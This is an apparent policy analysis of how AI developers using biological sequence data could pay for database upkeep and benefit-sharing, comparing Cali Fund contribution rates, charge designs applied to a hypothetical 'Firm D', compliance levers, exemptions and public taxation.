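The Cali Fund asks companies for 1 per cent of profit or 0.1 per cent of revenue, and they will presumably choose the smaller amount. Makowska-Curran (2026), in *From global biodiversity commitments to local action*, used the accounts of 21,690 companies in 100 countries that meet the fund's criteria, and estimated that the fund would receive $3.6 billion a year if all of them paid the smaller amount. Charging them all on revenue, or all on profit, would roughly double that.

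Profit is an unstable basis for calculating payments. About a fifth of eligible companies in the information and AI sector made a loss in 2023 and would have paid nothing. Makowska-Curran compared 2023 with a three-year average and found that 17 per cent of companies across all sectors moved between paying on revenue, paying on profit and paying nothing, although their use of sequence data had probably changed much less than their profits.

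Companies can also shift profits between countries more easily than revenue, though they shift both. Companies registered in Ireland would owe $205 million, mainly because multinationals register there for tax reasons. Makowska-Curran concludes that a stable income would require either a charge on revenue alone or a minimum payment for every company above the thresholds.

A revenue charge is hard on companies with thin margins. A charge of 0.1 per cent of revenue would take a tenth of the profit of a company with a 1 per cent profit margin, but a five-hundredth of the profit of one with a 50 per cent margin. A low minimum payment is probably a better way to make loss-making companies contribute, because it would take less from low-margin businesses such as supermarkets.

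No calculation gives the right rate. A government can set a pollution tax at the cost of the damage, but using sequence data doesn't directly harm biodiversity, as Makowska-Curran notes. The designers could instead derive the rate from a budget. If databases needed $30 million a year from developers with combined relevant sales of $10 billion, the rate would be 0.3 per cent. The designers could also charge more to companies that depend heavily on the data, but this would require grading thousands of companies, most of which would argue for a lower grade.

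Companies may care as much about predictability as about the rate. Covington describes a firm that plans to spend five years developing an enzyme from mushroom genome data and forecasts ten years of sales. Its finance chief can't judge the project without knowing whether the charge applies to the enzyme or the whole company, and whether it might double later. Fixing the rate for ten years could address much of this concern.

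### Who receives it, and in what form

Paying countries according to how many sequences came from them would, on the available records, send much of the money to rich countries. Makowska-Curran found that this rule would give 47.8 per cent to a group made up of Western Europe and countries such as Canada and Australia, and only 6.4 per cent to African countries. Canada alone accounts for 29 per cent of the sequences labelled with a country. Replacing each count with its logarithm, which shrinks the biggest totals, would cut the Western group's share to 16 per cent. This seemingly technical choice would therefore redirect about a third of the money.

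Scholz and colleagues propose a scheme that avoids part of this problem. Only low- and middle-income countries would be paid. They would apply for money for specific projects, and those that contribute more sequences would receive more. Countries would then gain by letting scientists sample neglected species. But they might also gain by uploading poor or repetitive sequences, so the databases would need quality checks.

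Database operators are simpler to pay because they have budgets and known costs. A fund could reserve a fixed fraction of its income for them, say a third, and divide it among the databases in rough shares. Choosing that fraction would be a political decision, but at least it would be easy to recognize as one.

Developers could also contribute in kind. The Federation of American Scientists suggests tools for managing scientific collections, whose labels are often incomplete or wrong. Samples collected before 1990, for example, generally lack a latitude and longitude. An AI system could use old field notes to suggest likely locations for a curator to check. This help might be worth more to the collection than it cost the developer, but the collection would still need money to pay the curator.

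### Five instruments applied to one developer

Suppose Firm D has annual revenue of $300 million and profit of $15 million. Its protein-design model brings in $60 million of that revenue, and it spent $40 million on training this year. The table shows what it would owe under five instruments, and how the amount would change in other years.

| Instrument | This year | If the model's sales double and profit reaches $30 million | If Firm D makes a loss | If it trains no model |
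|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-wide rate: 0.1 per cent of revenue | $300,000 | $360,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Company-wide rate: 1 per cent of profit | $150,000 | $300,000 | Nothing | $150,000 |
| 1 per cent of the model's sales | $600,000 | $1.2 million | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| 1 per cent of training spending | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | Nothing |
| 2 per cent of half a $50 million database budget | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
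| Depositing data or releasing weights after a delay | No cash | No cash | No cash | No cash |

The size of each payment depends mostly on the rate. Firm D would pay $500,000 at 0.17 per cent of revenue, 3.3 per cent of profit, 0.83 per cent of the model's sales or 1.25 per cent of training spending. The instruments differ more in which companies have to pay and what those companies would do to pay less.

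A company-wide rate is easy to verify because auditors already check revenue and profit. But it gives companies no incentive to use less public data, since Firm D would owe the same whether the protein model made up 2 per cent of its business or all of it. Firm D could also move the model into a subsidiary with $60 million in sales, $4 million in profit and $15 million in assets. That subsidiary would exceed only one of the Cali Fund's three thresholds and owe nothing, while the parent company could say it no longer used sequence data.

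A charge on the model's sales grows with its commercial success, and a developer that gives its model away pays nothing. Firm D could reduce the charge by bundling the model with cloud computing and attributing most of the price to the computing. The rate would also have to be higher than the Cali Fund's 0.1 per cent, at which Firm D would owe just $60,000 on the model's sales.

A charge on training spending brings in money before a product exists, but it favors firms that train cheaply over firms that use little public data. Firm D could adapt someone else's published weights for $1 million and owe $10,000. It would also owe the charge only when it trained, so a single training run followed by five years of steady sales would bring in $400,000, compared with $3 million under the product charge.

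The share of a database budget resembles the influenza scheme, in which companies split a known cost. It suits the upkeep argument because Firm D's payment depends on what the databases need, but this also means the payment would not rise if the model became hugely profitable. The hard part is justifying the 2 per cent. If operators based shares on downloads, Firm D would download each file once and copy it internally. If 50 companies paid equal shares and half dropped out, the rest would have to pay $1 million each, or the databases would lose $12.5 million.

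Under an in-kind duty, Firm D might deposit 500 protein structures from finished projects. Replacing them would cost about $50 million in laboratory work by the Protein Data Bank's estimate, though many scientists would value them at much less. Checking them would cost the archive about $210,000 at the US centre's 2023 rate, so Firm D should pay that too. Firm D would prefer to deposit its least interesting structures, but a rule covering every structure more than five years old would leave it less choice.

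A duty to release weights after three years has a similar weakness, because Firm D could move its customers to a better model before releasing the old one. Old models can still be very useful, as AlphaFold 2 is. The rule would also need an exception for models that could help someone design a dangerous virus, and companies would have a reason to exaggerate that danger.

Combining instruments would close some of these gaps. Firm D might pay 0.5 per cent of the model's sales ($300,000), but never less than 0.05 per cent of its total revenue ($150,000). The minimum would limit how much it could save by relabelling its sales. A separate duty to deposit old structures would return the kind of data that the Protein Data Bank (PDB) most lacks.

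### Proposals from scientists and policy groups

The Federation of American Scientists wants AI companies to buy a licence from scientific collections. The proposal follows an existing practice in American research called cooperative stewardship, in which facilities are mostly free for open science but charge companies for proprietary work. Major US facilities generally recover the full cost of serving commercial users but don't rely on them as a main source of income. Under the proposal, developers of non-proprietary scientific models would get the same favourable access as other scientists.

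The federation acknowledges that AI companies might refuse to pay and stop using the collections. It expects them to find that information pieced together from papers is less complete and produces worse models. This is plausible for a herbarium with a million pressed plants that nobody has photographed, because the herbarium controls the only source. The same reasoning fails for the PDB, because a company that refused the licence could train on an old copy.

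Scholz and colleagues propose collecting money without restricting access. Their options include a small levy on the chemicals and disposable equipment that laboratories use for sequencing, a fee on bio-based products, and contributions from rich countries' development budgets. The levy would be simple to collect from a few manufacturers. But it would fall on the laboratories that fill the databases, and an AI developer that only downloads sequences would pay nothing. A fee on products would come much closer to charging those who profit.

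### What would make developers comply

Voluntary payments have raised very little so far. Makowska-Curran estimated that they could bring the Cali Fund $929 million a year, assuming, among other things, that about half of drug companies and 15 per cent of information and AI companies would be inclined to take part. Those assumptions came from other voluntary schemes because no scheme for sequence data had a track record. In a slower version of the forecast, the fund would receive a tenth of that amount, about $93 million, in 2026. EconoTimes reported that by October it had received $7,085 since its launch. Some companies were also resisting the idea behind the fund. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) describes documents in which IFPMA, the drug industry's international federation, called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale.

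Research funders can enforce data sharing effectively, as genomics showed, because they can withhold a laboratory's funding. A funder could require grantees to deposit their data and to pass the same duty on to any company that licenses their model. This would cover university spin-offs and companies with public grants, but not a large developer that pays for its own research.

Governments are also big customers. The Federation of American Scientists wants US agencies to prefer AI models trained on data from scientific collections when they buy tools for science and technology. That would reward developers for using good data, whether or not they paid for it. An agency could easily add a condition that the developer contribute to the collections' upkeep. Firm D would probably pay $300,000 to keep a $10 million government contract. The United States could impose this condition without joining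 the biodiversity convention.

Database operators could sell a high-volume service alongside their free downloads, as Wikimedia Enterprise does for Wikipedia. The price would have to exceed the cost of running the service in order to help fund biocurators, but if it were too high, developers would use the free files instead.

Only national law could compel payment from a self-funded company that wants neither grants nor public contracts. A government could make payment a condition of selling a model in its territory, which would also apply to foreign companies that wanted to sell there.

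Certificates give companies protection from claims in return for payment. If Firm D sees a 5 per cent chance that a source country will bring an $8 million claim over its training data, it should be willing to pay up to $400,000 for a certificate that rules the claim out. If only half the likely claimants recognised the certificate, it would be worth about $200,000, and that protection alone would no longer justify a payment of $300,000.

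A Cali Fund certificate can't yet guarantee even that much, because the Convention on Biological Diversity's draft from Yerevan leaves each country to decide whether to recognise it. According to the Convention's *Minutes of the meeting* (2026), members of the fund's steering committee still disagreed in April about what certificates were for. The committee also discussed a trial of the fund, which several governments and companies wanted to join. But it thought a trial would be more useful for testing how companies pay than for testing contribution rates or legal certainty, which companies complain about most.

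### Would a duty discourage open science?

Requiring companies to pay before they download data would interrupt scientific exchange as well as AI training. According to Scholz and colleagues, users download all or part of the international sequence archives 34 million times a year, and nearly all of some 750 other sequence databases depend on them directly. Access agreements alone interrupted exchange at HapMap and GISAID.

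A charge on sales avoids most of this, because a student or database operator would notice no change. Covington warns that unclear rules could still lead companies to drop promising research, but its examples are invented and it names no project that a company has abandoned. Covington advises companies on these rules, and its partner Bart Van Vooren represents industry on the Cali Fund's steering committee. Firm D's $300,000 payment would be less than 1 per cent of its training costs, so uncertainty about future claims seems more likely to deter companies than the payment itself.

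Giving nothing back can discourage openness too. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) argue that AI companies have broken the web's old exchange of content for credit and traffic, and that publishers are responding by blocking access. They report that online information has become measurably less open, with the most valuable material the most likely to disappear. Scientists don't seem to be withholding protein structures in the same way, perhaps because journals and funders require them to deposit their data. The risk is greater for data that no journal requires, such as a company's unpublished measurements.

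### Developers outside the scheme

Many AI developers are already outside the biodiversity convention because they are in the United States, which is not a party to it. Makowska-Curran left American companies out of the estimates for this reason. A scheme that charged companies according to where they are registered would miss many of the most important developers and give others a reason to move.

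Charging firms according to where their customers are would work better than charging them according to where they are based. If a California firm made $90 million of its sales in countries with a payment law, it would owe them $90,000 at 0.1 per cent of revenue. Moving its headquarters would not change that amount as long as it kept selling there. Governments might still hesitate, because the United States has threatened tariffs over other countries' taxes on digital services.

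Companies can avoid a country's data as well as its territory. Scholz and colleagues warn that if each country set its own terms, users would choose sequences from places without restrictions, such as the United States and Germany. Scientists would then neglect data from the species-rich countries where conservation needs it most. A single payment for all sequence data removes that incentive, because Firm D would save nothing by leaving out sequences from Peru.

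There is no good evidence yet on whether companies would relocate to avoid an obligation, because the main scheme is voluntary. The amounts in the Firm D example would hardly pay for moving a laboratory, but they might influence where a company registers a subsidiary, which costs much less.

### Overlapping duties

Companies have better evidence for this complaint. Inf'OGM, a French news service critical of the biotechnology industry, reports in *The Cali Fund* that about twenty countries have already adopted their own benefit-sharing rules for sequence data. If each of them charged Firm D 0.1 per cent of its total revenue, Firm D would owe $6 million, or 40 per cent of its profit. This is a worst case, since a country would normally charge only for its own resources, but Firm D might have to hire lawyers to establish that.

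Treaties can also overlap. In one of Covington's examples, a seed company develops drought-resistant rice with data from a seed bank covered by the Plant Treaty, and can't tell whether it also owes the Cali Fund.

In the June draft of Friends of the Cali Fund's *Government Joint Statement* (2026), some governments commit to avoiding duplicate demands under national laws and stacked obligations under other treaties. The statement would create no legal duty, and it would help little unless the countries whose laws cause the overlap signed it. A more reliable solution would let companies subtract payments under one scheme from what they owed under another. If Firm D had paid Brazil $100,000 for the same use of data, its $300,000 contribution to the fund would fall to $200,000.

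### Small and non-commercial developers

Exempting small companies would reduce revenue only slightly. Makowska-Curran calculated that doubling all three of the Cali Fund's thresholds would excuse 43.5 per cent of eligible companies but reduce contributions under full compliance by only 7.4 per cent. Halving the thresholds would add more than 14,000 companies but raise contributions by just 5.5 per cent. Most of the money would come from large companies, with the top 100 contributing more than a quarter, so there is little financial reason to pursue start-ups.

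A company that grew just past the thresholds would go from owing nothing to owing about $50,000, and Covington worries that start-ups might put off growing or struggle to explain the risk to investors. The rules could instead apply the rate only to revenue above $50 million. Firm D would then pay 0.1 per cent of $250 million, or $250,000, and a company with $51 million in revenue would pay $1,000.

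Universities and non-profit institutes need an exemption for a different reason. They already return much of what they make by publishing it, and a charge on training could use up a small laboratory's computing budget. The exemption should depend on the activity as well as the organisation, so that a company can't avoid the charge by having a non-profit train its model. A charge on sales would apply to the company but not to the non-profit.

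### Paying through taxes instead

Governments could drop the special obligation, tax companies as usual and fund the databases properly. If the world's biological databases cost $60 million a year, the OECD's mostly rich member countries could cover that for about 4 cents per resident.

Taxation would also avoid much of the work of designing a levy. Officials wouldn't have to define "indirect use", trace sequences or decide whether a chatbot had learned from UniProt. At the US federal rate, Firm D would pay about $3.15 million in tax on its $15 million profit, more than ten times its contribution at the Cali Fund's revenue rate. A new fund also has running costs, and governments have almost certainly spent more on the Cali Fund's committee meetings than the fund has collected.

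Some writers want a tax aimed at AI. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) argue in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that a tax is the best way to secure the public's position as a co-owner of AI. In *The idiot’s case for taxing AI to subsidize human journalists and scientists*, Pearce (2026) presents a tax as a simple alternative to the technical debates over scraping, fair use and licensing. But a special tax would bring back some of the complexity because, unlike with an ordinary profit tax, legislators would have to decide whether a drug company with its own protein model counts as an AI company.

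Inf'OGM reports that the main industrial users of sequence data want states to finance the Cali Fund voluntarily, in which case taxpayers would pay. Public funding could still be a good idea, but it would spare these companies a payment without necessarily raising their taxes.

The bigger problem is that governments don't reliably spend the money. Carbon Brief reports that developed countries missed their target of providing at least $20 billion a year for nature in developing countries by 2025. Delegates in Yerevan also pointed to a 27 per cent fall in environmental funding for 2026 to 2030. Databases have done better, at least the PDB, whose US grants recently rose. Public funding therefore looks like a sensible way to pay for database upkeep, with developers' contributions covering any shortfall. It works less well for source countries, because a government that taxes Firm D has no duty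 to send any of the money to Cameroon or Peru.
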